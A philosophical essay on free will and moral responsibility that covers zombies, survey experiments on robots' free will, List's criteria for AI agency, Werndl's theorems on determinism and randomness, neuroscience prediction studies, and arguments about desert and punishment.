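Levy doubts that anybody is responsible, because he thinks luck undermines responsibility, so his argument concerns only what responsibility would require. Madva thinks the second step begs the question against P. F. Strawson's followers. A zombie who shouts that she will never forgive you feels no resentment. She can't care whether other people wish her well, and she has no goodwill or ill will towards them. If responsibility depends on the capacity for such feelings, we can do a lot that zombies can't.

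Madva also finds it absurd to wholeheartedly blame someone you are certain can't feel anything in response, and thinks that someone who can't feel blame has no standing to blame others. This fits the test of the all-knowing judge, who treats wrongdoers slightly worse after death because they deserve it. The judge could lock up a zombie version of Jones, but nothing he did would feel bad to the zombie, so it is unclear how the zombie could get what Jones deserves.

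But even if zombies can't be responsible, they might still have free will, which is only the control that responsibility requires. The zombie version of Jones still spends a week planning the murder, and would still have put the poison away for a good enough reason. A zombie might have all the control that we have but lack something else that responsibility requires, just as a tourist may be able to fill in a ballot paper but not have a vote. To show that zombies lack free will, Strawson's followers would need to argue that feelings are part of the control itself, perhaps because nothing can count as a reason for someone to whom nothing matters.

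A world of zombies also wouldn't contain all of our moral practice. Its inhabitants would accept the same excuses and send the same people to prison, but Strawson thought that feelings such as resentment and guilt were central to the practice, and nobody there would have them.

### Robots that act just like people

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, tested what people think about this by telling students at Georgia State University about future robots that look, talk and act so much like humans that only something like an X-ray could reveal the difference. One robot yells when a car door slams on its hand, another frees a dog's trapped paw, and another stands in a shop deciding between Corn Flakes and Rice Krispies. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, some read that the robots were programmed from the start with everything they needed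 to know, and a control group read about humans who did the same things. The students rated their agreement with statements about free will, responsibility, emotions and other capacities on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers analysed answers from 324 of them.

The students attributed much less free will and responsibility to the robots than to the humans. The test statistics imply gaps of roughly 1.5 standard deviations for free will and 1.25 for responsibility. The robots' average scores were near the middle of the scale, so the students were probably unsure about them. Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences attributed more free will and responsibility to them.

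In a second study, with 278 students in the analysis, the researchers described the robots either as really feeling pain and emotions or as only appearing to. Students attributed more free will to the conscious robots, but the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). Consciousness had no significant effect on responsibility. The effect on free will disappeared when the researchers took into account how far students thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt and pride. Students' beliefs about whether the robots could experience sounds or smells didn't account for the effect in the same way. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people think an agent is free only if things can matter to it, which requires feelings.

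These results only weakly support that idea, though it is reasonable. The researchers didn't vary emotions separately from consciousness, so students who found the robots freer for some other reason might also have credited them with more emotions. The effect of calling the robots conscious was also much smaller than the gap between robots and humans in the first study. Joshua Shepherd had found stronger effects in 2015, when he asked about a robot called Sal who either steals or returns a wallet. People tended to hold Sal responsible only if they had read that such robots were conscious. Perhaps, as with Bill and Universe A, people answer differently when they judge a particular act.

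Whether the robots had learned from experience or had come fully programmed also made no detectable difference in either study. The programmed robots had all the information they needed to behave appropriately in any situation, so they sound rather like Block's. Philosophers who think it matters how a robot produces its behaviour might have expected students to find the learning robots freer. The researchers suggest that people may think of all robots as programmed, and that a few sentences of description didn't change this.

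List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that an AI system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does, in the sense that its beliefs and goals make the difference to its actions. This criterion doesn't mention feelings. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List thinks we should ask whether assuming that it does best explains its behaviour. The system's algorithms can be deterministic, because a full description of its circuits may allow only one next step while a description of its beliefs and goals leaves several open. Block's robot is a difficult case for this criterion, because somebody who saw only its behaviour would explain that behaviour very well by attributing goals to the robot, although it has none. List can deal with this, since he allows that a good explanation may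 be evidence of a capacity without constituting it. He describes his criterion as pragmatic, and meeting it wouldn't show that a machine deserved blame in the basic sense.

### Descriptions that assume the answer

We can coherently describe a copy of our world where people follow a script, consult enormous lists or came into existence this morning. We can also describe a deterministic copy where everybody does what they do here. None of these descriptions mentions free will, so people with different theories can accept the same description and still disagree about whether free will is missing.

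Someone might instead ask us to imagine a world exactly like ours, with the same history and laws, except that nobody in it has free will. This assumes that free will could be absent while everything else stayed the same. An agent-causal libertarian might accept that assumption. But for a compatibilist, a world with the same history and laws would also have free will, just as a chess game with the same rules and moves as one that ended in checkmate would also end in checkmate.

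Being able to imagine such a world doesn't show that it is possible. Khawaja notes that most of Chalmers's opponents object to his step from what we can conceive to what is possible. Someone who hasn't noticed that 91 is 7 times 13 may think he can imagine that it is prime. Similarly, if free will consists in capacities that people have whenever they weigh reasons and act on them, someone who seems to imagine those capacities without free will has only failed to notice what free will is.

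Compatibilists can also assume the answer. If they describe a deterministic copy as a world where Jones "controls his actions in every way that matters", they have already decided that he doesn't need an open future to have free will. They should say instead that Jones recognises reasons and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. An incompatibilist can accept this and still deny that Jones has free will, so describing his deterministic world in more detail won't settle the disagreement.

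## Whether any observation could tell such worlds apart

To an incompatibilist, it matters whether Alice, who hesitated and then told the truth, had more than one possible future. Scientists might not be able to find out by checking whether choices like hers follow a rule or look like chance, because a process can follow a strict rule and still look exactly like chance, even to someone who measures it very precisely.

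### A rule that behaves like a coin

Pick a number at random between 0 and 1, with every part of the range equally likely. Double it, drop the whole part (so that 1.7484 becomes 0.7484), and keep repeating this. At each step, report only whether the number is below one half. If the starting number is 0.4371, the first six reports are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
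| Number | 0.4371 | 0.8742 | 0.7484 | 0.4968 | 0.9936 | 0.9872 |
| Below one half? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Under the rule, the starting number determines every report, but someone who sees only the reports can't tell them from tosses of a fair coin. There are eight possible sequences of three reports, and each comes from one eighth of the possible starting numbers. "Yes, no, no", for example, comes from the numbers between 0.375 and 0.5. Each sequence therefore has a probability of 1/8, as it would with three coin tosses. In general, every sequence of *n* reports has a probability of 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so earlier reports don't help predict the next one.

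This is easiest to see in binary, where doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Each report gives one more binary digit of the starting number, and those digits are random because we picked the number at random. The starting number resembles the record hidden in the brain of Alice's deterministic copy, because it already contains the whole list of results.

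Measuring the number more precisely helps only for a while. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, imagines an observer who can tell which of many equal cells the number is in. If there are 1,024 cells, she can predict the next nine reports, but the tenth is as uncertain as a coin toss. To predict one more report, she has to measure twice as precisely. If she measures at every step, she sees the number move from its current cell to one of two others, each equally often. A truly random process that jumped between the cells with the same probabilities would look the same to her.

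The history of the reports doesn't reveal the rule either. Suppose we report whether the number is below one third instead of one half. If the latest report is "no", the probability that the next is "yes" is 1/2 if the one before it was "yes", but only 1/6 if it was "no". The earlier report matters because it gives some information about the current number. But random processes can also depend on their past, so this pattern isn't a sign of determinism.

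### Werndl's theorems

The philosopher of science Charlotte Werndl studies how widely this holds in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009). She calls a deterministic system and a random process observationally equivalent if they give the same predictions, meaning that our observations of the system can take the same values as the process, and every sequence of values has the same probability in both.

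Mathematicians can construct an observationally equivalent deterministic system for any random process by treating each complete history of the process as a possible starting state. Werndl calls this a "cheat", because the starting state already contains the whole future. It would be more interesting if the deterministic systems that scientists already use could produce the same observations as the random processes they use.

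The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov expected that the deterministic systems studied in science couldn't produce the same observations as random processes. But Werndl (2011) explains in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* that, from the 1960s onwards, mathematicians found many that could. One is a ball that moves without friction on a table with rounded obstacles. Others include some models of gases as colliding hard balls and a well-known simplified model of the weather.

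How random these systems look depends on how precisely we observe them. Some match coin tosses exactly if we observe them only coarsely, in steps. But Werndl proves that, under mild conditions, there is a finer level of precision at which no series of independent tosses matches the system, because each state limits what the next one can be. Another kind of random process, called a Markov process, can still match many strongly chaotic systems. However precisely we observe such a system, some Markov process matches it to that precision. In a Markov process, the probabilities for the next result depend only on the present one, as in a board game where you roll a die to move from the square you are on. For systems that change continuously, such as the ball on the table, Werndl reports a similar result using processes that stay in each state for a fixed time before jumping to another.

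The standard definition of a match allows rare exceptions. Belanger objected that these exceptions might come at regular intervals, which an observer could notice. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Werndl agrees that this would be a problem but replies that some systems match without any exceptions, including a simple equation that meteorologists have used to model temperature.

These theorems don't cover every deterministic system. In many systems some of the motion is stable, so the strongest results don't apply to the whole system. Werndl also considers only classical physics, not quantum mechanics, and her examples include balls and weather models but no brains.

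But suppose that whether Alice lies depends on something in her brain that works like the doubling rule. If her world were deterministic, she would tell the truth every time God replayed her decision. Scientists could at best restore her brain to within a small margin of error, and given enough time, even a tiny error could change what she did. So they would see her sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth, whether or not her world was deterministic.

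### Evidence from other theories

Werndl leaves open the possibility of finding out whether a system is deterministic. If we could keep measuring more precisely, and kept finding finer differences of the kind a deterministic theory describes, that would favour the deterministic theory, while discovering that there were none would favour the random one.

In the meantime, related theories can provide indirect evidence. Observations of planets indirectly support Galileo's theory of falling bodies on earth because Newton's mechanics explains both. In *On Choosing Between Deterministic and Indeterministic Models*, Werndl (2011) argues that other successful Newtonian models similarly support a deterministic model of the ball on the table, but not a random process made up to match the ball's motion.

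Nolland disputes how much this can tell us about reality. Newton's theory of gravity is simple and unifies a great deal, yet it fails in some conditions. He thinks the success of a deterministic model supports the patterns we have observed, but gives much weaker support to what the model implies about details too fine to measure. In the doubling example, those details determine all the later reports. Similarly, physicists can explain the quantum experiments done so far with either a deterministic theory or one that includes real chance. Nolland therefore recommends agnosticism about which is true, and even about whether determinism and indeterminism differ in any fundamental physical way or are only features of our models.

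His caution about fine details seems right, because Newtonian mechanics is known to fail at very small scales. That weakens Werndl's indirect evidence if the question is whether the world is deterministic, and not just which model of the ball is better. But we can understand the difference between one possible future and several without being able to detect it. Nolland allows that there may be a fact about which kind of world we live in, and he says his argument doesn't address whether people are free. His argument is still awkward for libertarians, because if he is right, physics doesn't currently give them much reason to say that the world is indeterministic.

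### Predicting decisions from brain activity

Robert Northcott argues in *Free will is not a testable hypothesis* that finding out whether human decisions are determined, even while ignoring the rest of the universe, is not feasible now and may never be. He begins with free will as incompatibilists understand it.

To verify that people have this kind of free will, neuroscientists would have to show that nothing earlier in the brain fully determined the activity involved in a decision. Failing to find such a cause wouldn't be enough, because they already can't fully explain many actions. Scientists can sometimes rule out a cause, as they did when they showed that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. But they can't compare Alice with a control group of people who have no brain activity, and they can't isolate her decision from the rest of her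 brain. Northcott thinks they would need a complete causal account of how the brain works.

To show that people don't have this kind of free will, neuroscientists would have to predict decisions perfectly from brain activity that occurs before people are aware of deciding. In the best-known experiments, Benjamin Libet found that an electrical signal called the readiness potential begins more than 500 milliseconds before people make a simple movement, while people report deciding to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. But Libet recorded only cases where people did move, so his results don't show how often the signal occurs without a movement.

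In a later study, from 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues found brain activity that predicted simple choices up to ten seconds before people were aware of making them. In a 2013 study, they found activity that did so four seconds before. Their predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy Northcott cites is 80%, from a 2011 study by Itzhak Fried and colleagues.

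Both libertarians and determinists can accept these figures. Libertarians can say that earlier brain activity makes some choices more likely without settling them, and determinists can say that the equipment misses most of what is going on in the brain. Henry's friends might predict whether he will keep a promise with 80% accuracy without scanning his brain. The experiments also involve trivial actions, such as flexing a wrist, rather than decisions like whether to poison an uncle.

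Newer experiments wouldn't change Northcott's argument unless their predictions were close to perfect. He thinks even 90% accuracy would persuade hardly anyone, and that it would probably take something like 99%. He doubts neuroscientists will reach that level, because their best models of the brain are probabilistic. Nobody knows whether the relevant parts of the brain are also chaotic, but if they are, small errors in measuring them would grow as they do in the doubling example.

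Even perfect predictions of behavior might not convince everyone that people lack free will. Northcott mentions an imaginary society where everyone always does their duty. We could predict what people there would do, but perhaps they would still be choosing freely, though van Inwagen would deny this.

When Northcott calls free will untestable, he means that nobody can get evidence strong enough to change either side's mind. Weaker evidence is still possible. If perfect predictions would be evidence that decisions are determined, then their absence must be at least slight evidence that decisions are undetermined. But it is very slight. Suppose neuroscientists had only a 2% chance of managing perfect predictions by now if decisions are determined, and no chance if they aren't. Their failure is then 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely if decisions are undetermined, so someone who was 50%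 confident that decisions are undetermined should now be about 50.5% confident. This would be evidence only that decisions are undetermined, not that people control them.

### Detecting agent causation

Proving that Alice's choice was undetermined wouldn't show that she caused it in the way agent-causal libertarians mean. Two leading defenders of agent causation have admitted this. Timothy O'Connor wrote in 1995 that an agent-caused event would be "indistinguishable from one which was essentially random". Randolph Clarke wrote in 1993 that no observational evidence could show whether an indeterministic world like ours contains agent causation.

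Pereboom disagrees, and thinks we already have evidence against agent causation. Suppose the laws of physics give a 32% chance to the brain events involved in telling the truth in a situation like Alice's. If 10,000 people were in that situation, we could be almost certain that between about 3,050 and 3,350 of them would tell the truth. But if each person settles the matter herself, and the laws don't constrain her, there seems to be no reason for the total to fall within that range. It would be an even stranger coincidence if this happened with every other kind of choice too. Pereboom argues that we should expect free choices to depart from the probabilities physics gives, and that we have no evidence that they do.

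Libertarians can reply that agents' choices needn't be independent of these probabilities. Officials can often predict roughly how many couples will marry next year, though each couple decides for itself. A correct prediction is not a wild coincidence, because it is based on how people tend to choose. Perhaps Alice's reasons similarly give her a 32% tendency to tell the truth, and she causes her choice in a way that reflects this tendency. *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) makes the more limited claim that Pereboom's objection works if the laws are deterministic but not if they are statistical. *A Response to the Problem of Wild Coincidences* (Taggart 2020) argues that the objection fails even if agents can overrule the normal laws of physics.

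The comparison with marriages helps only up to a point, because officials base their predictions on earlier marriages, whereas the laws of physics also apply where there are no agents. A libertarian still has to explain why people's tendencies to choose match the probabilities that those laws give for the particles in their brains. She could say that an agent's power to choose always works within these probabilities. The match would then be no coincidence, but counting choices could not reveal agent causation. Or she could say that agents sometimes depart from the probabilities. Neuroscientists could then detect agent causation in principle, although they are far from being able to measure the relevant probabilities in a living brain.

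### Capacities that tests can detect

The capacities that compatibilists care about are much easier to detect. Northcott accepts that we can often observe whether someone has free will in the compatibilist sense, for example by finding out whether anyone is coercing them. Doctors could also check whether Smith responds to reasons during his rages, and whether he begins to do so after surgeons remove his tumour. They can't repeat the killing with a police officer in the room, but they can see how he behaves on similar occasions. Engineers likewise test brakes without recreating every journey on which a driver might need them.

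Watching behaviour isn't always enough, since only an engineer who opened up Block's robot would find that it was looking up its responses in a list. Testing how people make decisions is less helpful if free will also depends on their past, as Fischer and Ravizza think, because the tests wouldn't reveal that their world began this morning.

Whether we could tell a world without free will from ours depends on what that world lacks. If people there can't respond to reasons, tests would usually reveal it, at least if we could also look inside their heads. If the world lacks only an open future or agent causation, the difference might be impossible to detect. If people there have every capacity compatibilists ask for but still don't deserve blame, as sceptics say of us, no test of those capacities will show that they lack free will.

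### Experiments that weaken belief in free will

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people stop believing in free will. In a typical experiment, some participants read that scientists have shown free will to be an illusion, while others read something neutral. The researchers then compare the two groups' behavior, such as how often they cheat or how willing they are to help someone. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 145 of these experiments, Oliver Genschow and colleagues found that such methods weaken belief in free will somewhat. But after allowing for publication bias and small samples, they found little evidence that this changes how people behave.

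Even if these experiments had found large effects, they might have shown how disbelief in free will affects people, but not what a world without free will would be like. Reading a page about neuroscience doesn't take away anyone's ability to respond to reasons or leave them with only one possible future, so either both groups have free will or neither does.

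## Whether explaining moral practice counts as support for free will

Moral practice supports the claim that people have free will only if it is more likely to exist with free will than without it. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that support is. It is the probability of the practice if people have free will divided by its probability if they don't, and we multiply our earlier odds by it to get our new odds.

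Suppose a practice like ours has a probability of 0.9 whether or not people have free will. The ratio is then 1, and the practice is not evidence either way. If its probability is 0.9 with free will but 0.3 without it, the ratio is 3. Someone who started with even odds should move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 3 to 9, or 25%.

A theory can explain moral practice perfectly and still gain no support from it, if a rival theory explains the practice equally well. For example, a burglary would explain an open window, but on a hot night someone may have opened it to cool the room.

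### Four claims the practice might support

The answer depends on which claim about free will we have in mind.

| Claim | Is our moral practice more probable if the claim is true? |
|---|---|
| People judge one another by compatibilist criteria | Yes, somewhat |
| People have reasons-responsive capacities | Yes, much more probable |
| People have libertarian free will | Only because it requires capacities like these |
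| People deserve blame in the basic sense | Only because it requires capacities like these, unless people can detect desert |

If people judge by compatibilist criteria, we would expect Henry's friend to ask whether he was ill or under threat, not about physics. But people who thought that blame required an open future might ask the same questions if they assumed the future was open. Her failure to ask about determinism is therefore only weak evidence for compatibilist criteria. Judgements about people in deterministic worlds would be better evidence, but the survey results conflict.

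The case for reasons-responsive capacities is much stronger. When his friend complains, Henry may apologise, explain himself and set a reminder for next time. Creatures that couldn't recognise reasons could do this only by something like following a script or looking up their responses in an enormous list, which is possible but extremely unlikely. But hardly anyone in this debate denies that people have these capacities.

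Libertarian free will requires an open future, but a deterministic copy of our world would contain exactly the same praise and blame. For this practice to support libertarian free will, libertarians would need to show that intelligent, sociable creatures are less likely to develop it in deterministic worlds, and it is hard to see why they would be. Van Inwagen's argument doesn't show this, because the fact that people say some things are somebody's fault supports his first premise only if they would be less likely to say so if that premise were false.

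Basic desert is similar. Suppose Maya is 50% sure that people respond to reasons. She is also 50% sure that anyone who responds to reasons can deserve blame, and she thinks that nobody else can. Her confidence in basic desert is therefore 25%. She then learns about our moral practice, which she thinks is 90% likely if people respond to reasons and 30% likely if they don't. Her confidence that people respond to reasons should rise to 75%, and her confidence in desert to 37.5%. But she is still 50% sure that responding to reasons is enough for desert. If she had already been certain that people respond to reasons, learning about the practice would not have changed her confidence in desert.

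### List's argument from explanation

Scientists often accept that something exists because they can't explain what they observe without it. Christian List applies this reasoning to free will, and his is perhaps the strongest argument that explaining human behaviour supports it. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, says that free will in people consists of the same three things he looks for in AI systems. His argument that people have them runs roughly as follows:

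1. Our best explanations of human behaviour treat people as agents with goals, alternatives to choose from and control over what they do. We can't do without this picture, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
2. If our best explanations can't do without something, and it is compatible with the rest of science, we are justified, at least for now, in believing that it is real.
3. So we are justified in believing that agency, alternatives and control are real.

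List imagines asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. Each driver takes him where he asked. A physicist who tracked every particle would struggle to say what the two journeys had in common, but we can easily explain it by saying that each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there. List thinks that looking for free will in physics is as much of a mistake as concluding that unemployment is unreal because it isn't part of quantum mechanics.

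List argues that people can have alternatives even in a deterministic world, which has only one possible future, because a description in terms of beliefs and goals can leave open what a full physical description settles. He gives the same answer for AI systems. Under the doubling rule, for example, the exact number settles every later report, but the fact that it is below one half leaves the next report open. Similarly, many different brain states might amount to wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen, and they might lead to different actions. So even if Alice's complete physical state settles that she will tell the truth, her complete psychological state may not.

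List argues that this openness is real, though it can look like ignorance because anyone who knew the exact number could predict the next report. He made the point in an interview after the physicist Sean Carroll compared the openness to not knowing how a coin will land. A psychological description leaves out the positions of particles, but he thinks they don't belong in psychology. He and Marcus Pivato also describe an imaginary world with no most fundamental level, where ever more detailed descriptions are alternately deterministic and indeterministic, so nobody could say that the world was simply one or the other.

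This won't reassure an incompatibilist like van Inwagen. If determinism is true, facts about the distant past and the laws of nature rule out Alice's lying. Psychologists leave those facts out, but that doesn't give her any power over them.

Our best explanations also probably don't need alternatives of List's kind. He considers the suggestion that these explanations need only the options people believe they have, and replies that decision theorists distinguish the options someone has from the smaller set she considers. That is a good reply, but options can be more than beliefs without being open in his sense. A chess computer that always makes the same move in the same position still has other legal moves, and we explain its choice by comparing what those moves would have led to. Economists may need only this kind of comparison to explain why a shopper bought tea.

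The psychologist Cory Clark raises a related objection in *Free Will: Real or Illusion?*, an exchange between List, Caruso and Clark in *The Philosopher*. Suppose a man could choose either coffee or tea even with his genes, culture and tastes, the time of day and the price of drinks all held fixed. Clark thinks social scientists would then have no explanation for his choice and would treat it as noise. List answers that an open choice can still be predictable. His friends know that he practically never drinks alcohol, yet he could order wine at any restaurant. But a compatibilist can agree that List could order wine, since he would do so if he wanted to.

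### What Caruso grants and what he denies

Caruso accepts that people pursue goals, make choices of some sort and sometimes act because of their intentions, but he denies that this gives them the free will that basic desert requires. In his example, Farah has good reasons both to attend an important work meeting and to call in sick to see a friend who is in town for one day. Caruso argues that if her reasons leave the choice open, nothing about her settles what she does, and the result is a matter of luck. If her reasons settle it, she is like Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could "do no other" when he refused to take back his criticisms of the Church. Her psychology then leaves her only one option, which List thinks is incompatible with free will.

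List replies that having several options is different from choosing at random. On his view, people control a choice if they intentionally endorse it, could have chosen something else, and wouldn't have made it without that intention. This is convincing for his own restaurant orders, since he clearly prefers water, but less so for Farah, who has reasons to endorse both options. Her intention to call in sick explains why she misses the meeting, but not why she formed that intention instead of the other one.

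Caruso also argues, following Neil Levy, that luck undermines responsibility whether or not our choices are open. Luck affects both people's characters and the moment of choice, for example through their mood or which reasons happen to occur to them.

List answers with the example of a bank robber who had a difficult childhood. A judge might treat the childhood as a reason for leniency, but List thinks the robber can be responsible for the robbery without being responsible for everything that led him to it. That would be "ultimate responsibility", which in his view everyday responsibility doesn't require. This is much the same as the disagreement over Galen Strawson's claim that people must be responsible for their characters. The argument from explanation doesn't help to settle it, because social scientists can explain bank robberies without deciding what bank robbers deserve.

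List partly agrees. He says he and Caruso define free will differently, and that responsibility also requires the ability to think about moral norms, freedom from coercion and reasonable access to relevant information. He thinks people can meet these conditions. But he also agrees with Caruso that criminal justice systems should give up retribution, so he doesn't use his argument to defend making people suffer because they deserve it.

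### Would people blame one another anyway?

A band of early humans who hunt together might get angry with anyone who takes meat without helping. Freeloaders would then start to help or leave, and everyone else would eat better. The anger would have this effect whether or not the freeloaders deserved it. Debunking arguments use explanations of this kind to show that people would believe in desert even if there were no such thing.

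Waller thinks people have a deep biological urge to harm those who harm them, which he calls the "strikeback" response. According to *Singling Out the Agent*, this urge deters aggressors and helps hold societies together, and people feel it so strongly that they are certain it is justified. Fischborn (2023), in *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility*, proposes that judging people responsible evolved because it let groups act together against free riders, which was safer than one person confronting them alone.

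Evolution might explain excuses and exemptions too. Blaming people takes effort, and Science Trends' *An Evolutionary Perspective On Free Will Belief* suggests that we don't attribute free will to infants, for example, because blame wouldn't change what they do. Gibson argues that people took intentions into account from early on when judging responsibility, although other evolutionary accounts either contradict this or don't address it.

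These are hypotheses about people who left little trace of how they blamed one another, so the details may well be wrong. But a debunking argument requires only that blame was useful enough to develop even if nobody deserved it. If the practice is equally probable whether or not people deserve blame, the likelihood ratio for desert is 1, and the practice isn't evidence for or against desert. Similarly, if a friend predicts rain every Saturday, his prediction isn't evidence about this Saturday's weather, though it may still rain. People may likewise deserve blame even if the practice of blaming them is no evidence that they do.

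Compatibilists can reply that these explanations depend on agents responding to reasons. Anger deters freeloaders only if they notice it, understand what provoked it and behave differently. If free will consists of capacities like these, evolution explains how people learned to recognise free will, just as it explains how animals came to see light.

This reply is good but incomplete, because deterrence requires less of a creature than many compatibilists do. A dog can learn from scolding not to steal food without understanding that stealing wrongs anyone, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require people to recognise some moral reasons. The evolutionary explanations also don't mention desert, so a compatibilist who believes in it still has to argue that creatures with these capacities deserve blame.

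Debunking arguments may also undermine beliefs that few of us would give up. Evolution would probably have made people think that pain is bad whether or not it is, yet few of us conclude that we have no reason to think it is bad. Sceptics need to explain why beliefs about desert are more open to doubt. They could say that those beliefs rest on anger, which is a poor guide to truth, but someone can judge that a wrongdoer deserves punishment without feeling angry.

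### Why people think their choices are undetermined

The widespread belief that our choices are undetermined would be good evidence for libertarianism if people held it because they could detect that their choices were open. Nichols thinks they can't detect this. According to a review of his book *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people usually expect events to have causes, but when they look into their own minds they don't find anything that determined their choices. Because they trust introspection too much, they infer that nothing determined them. They would believe this even if hidden causes determined every choice they made.

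Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, objects that people often see no cause for an event without concluding that it has none. If a ball lands in a potted plant and the lights immediately go out, nobody infers that the lights went out indeterministically. Nichols could reply that people especially overestimate how well they understand their own choices, as they do with locks and bicycles. But Kissel points out that people think of locks and bicycles as deterministic mechanisms, so the comparison can hardly explain why they think their choices are undetermined.

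Kissel suggests that people confuse what reasons require with what causes bring about. Someone who wants to eat well might choose between three dishes, one high in protein, one high in vitamins and one that is a good source of energy. Her reasons don't require her to choose any particular dish, so she concludes that nothing causes her to.

If either explanation is right, people would believe their choices were undetermined whether or not they were, so the belief doesn't support libertarianism. This doesn't show that our choices are determined, or that libertarians have no other arguments. Nichols thinks blame can survive without this belief. He even defends retributive attitudes, because he thinks some intuitions need no further justification.

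### What intuitions are worth

It seems obvious to most people that Jones deserves blame for poisoning his uncle. In *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, Cova describes three views of the role such an intuition can play in the free will debate. On the weak view, it only determines who has the burden of proof. On the moderate view, it is evidence, though other evidence may outweigh it. On the strong view, it can help settle what the debate is about, perhaps by fixing the meaning of "free will", so no adequate theory can ignore it.

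The strong view helps little with questions of desert. People once had firm intuitions about witches, and could agree on what "witch" meant without anyone deserving to burn. The moderate view is more promising, but a doctor's hunch is good evidence largely because she has learned what was wrong with earlier patients, and nobody has been able to check judgements about desert that way.

Sceptics can't simply ignore these judgements, though. Pereboom's argument begins with the intuition that Professor Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists make him more selfish. If evolution makes all our intuitions about blame worthless, Pereboom can't rely on this one.

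The weak view doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. The legal scholar Stephen Morse, a compatibilist, thinks it should fall on anyone who rejects common sense. He says he will go on believing in robust responsibility until someone produces an incontrovertible argument against it. Caruso (2020), in *Justice without Retribution*, replies that the burden falls on those who hold the belief when they use it to justify harming others. Similarly, a newspaper should check a tip that could end somebody's career before printing it.

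Caruso borrows a distinction between two burdens of proof. If nothing practical depends on a question, the side with the better evidence should win, but if a mistake would do serious harm, that harm should determine who has to prove their case and how well they have to prove it. Morse could reply that giving up responsibility also does harm, but this would have to outweigh the harm of long prison sentences that people may not deserve.

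### Punishment and reasonable doubt

Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that seriously harmful blame, including harsh retributive punishment, is justified only if nobody can reasonably doubt that the person blamed acted freely. Someone who is 75% sure that people have free will might reasonably stay annoyed with another person, but 75% seems much too low to justify making anyone suffer in prison.

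In Vilhauer's main example, neuroscientists force a device into Skip's brain that may randomly take over his practical reasoning and make him do terrible things. Skip then commits a grisly murder. Nobody, including Skip, can tell whether the device caused the murder. Other neuroscientists find and remove the device. Vilhauer thinks that even if there were a 99% chance that the device hadn't operated, it would be wrong to make Skip suffer for the murder, though it might be sensible to detain him for observation.

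Vilhauer then argues that anyone who finds the debate about free will worthwhile should accept that there is reasonable doubt. If working on the other side's objections can bring us closer to the truth, some of those objections must be reasonable, and reasonable objections are grounds for reasonable doubt. Harmless praise needs much less certainty. If Pip saved a man from a shark, we can praise him even though he might have had a device that made him heroic, because being wrong would do little harm.

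The weakest step in the argument is the inference that doubt about free will is reasonable because objections to free will are useful. Philosophers have learned a lot about infinity from Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but it doesn't follow that anyone can reasonably doubt that things move. Still, the arguments for free will scepticism are harder to dismiss than Zeno's, and it would be surprising if every philosopher who accepts them were being unreasonable.

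A retributivist might accept that there is reasonable doubt but deny that it matters. Kolber argued that retributivists, who want proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, need similar confidence in their claims about what individuals deserve. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* disputes this. Juries apply that standard to whether someone committed a crime, and nobody expects prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that property rights are legitimate before a court jails a burglar. But a mistaken theory of desert could harm far more people than a mistaken verdict, so it would be strange to be careful only about verdicts.

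Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, argues that the same standard should apply to the quarantine with which Caruso, a sceptic, would replace retributive punishment, since it could mean detaining dangerous people for decades. Caruso replies that any harm to them is an unintended side effect of protecting the public. Shaw answers that a judge who orders detention intends to take away the person's liberty, and that losing liberty is itself a harm. She still thinks Caruso can probably meet the standard, because the case for protecting people from danger doesn't depend on whether anyone has free will.

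Vilhauer's argument doesn't rule out all punishment either. *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation* (Vilhauer 2024) defends punishing people even if nobody has free will, provided we would consent to the system if we assumed we would be the ones punished. A compatibilist who is 90% sure that Jones deserves to suffer could therefore accept Vilhauer's argument without changing her mind about free will. She could still support sending Jones to prison, but only for reasons that would hold even if he didn't deserve to suffer.
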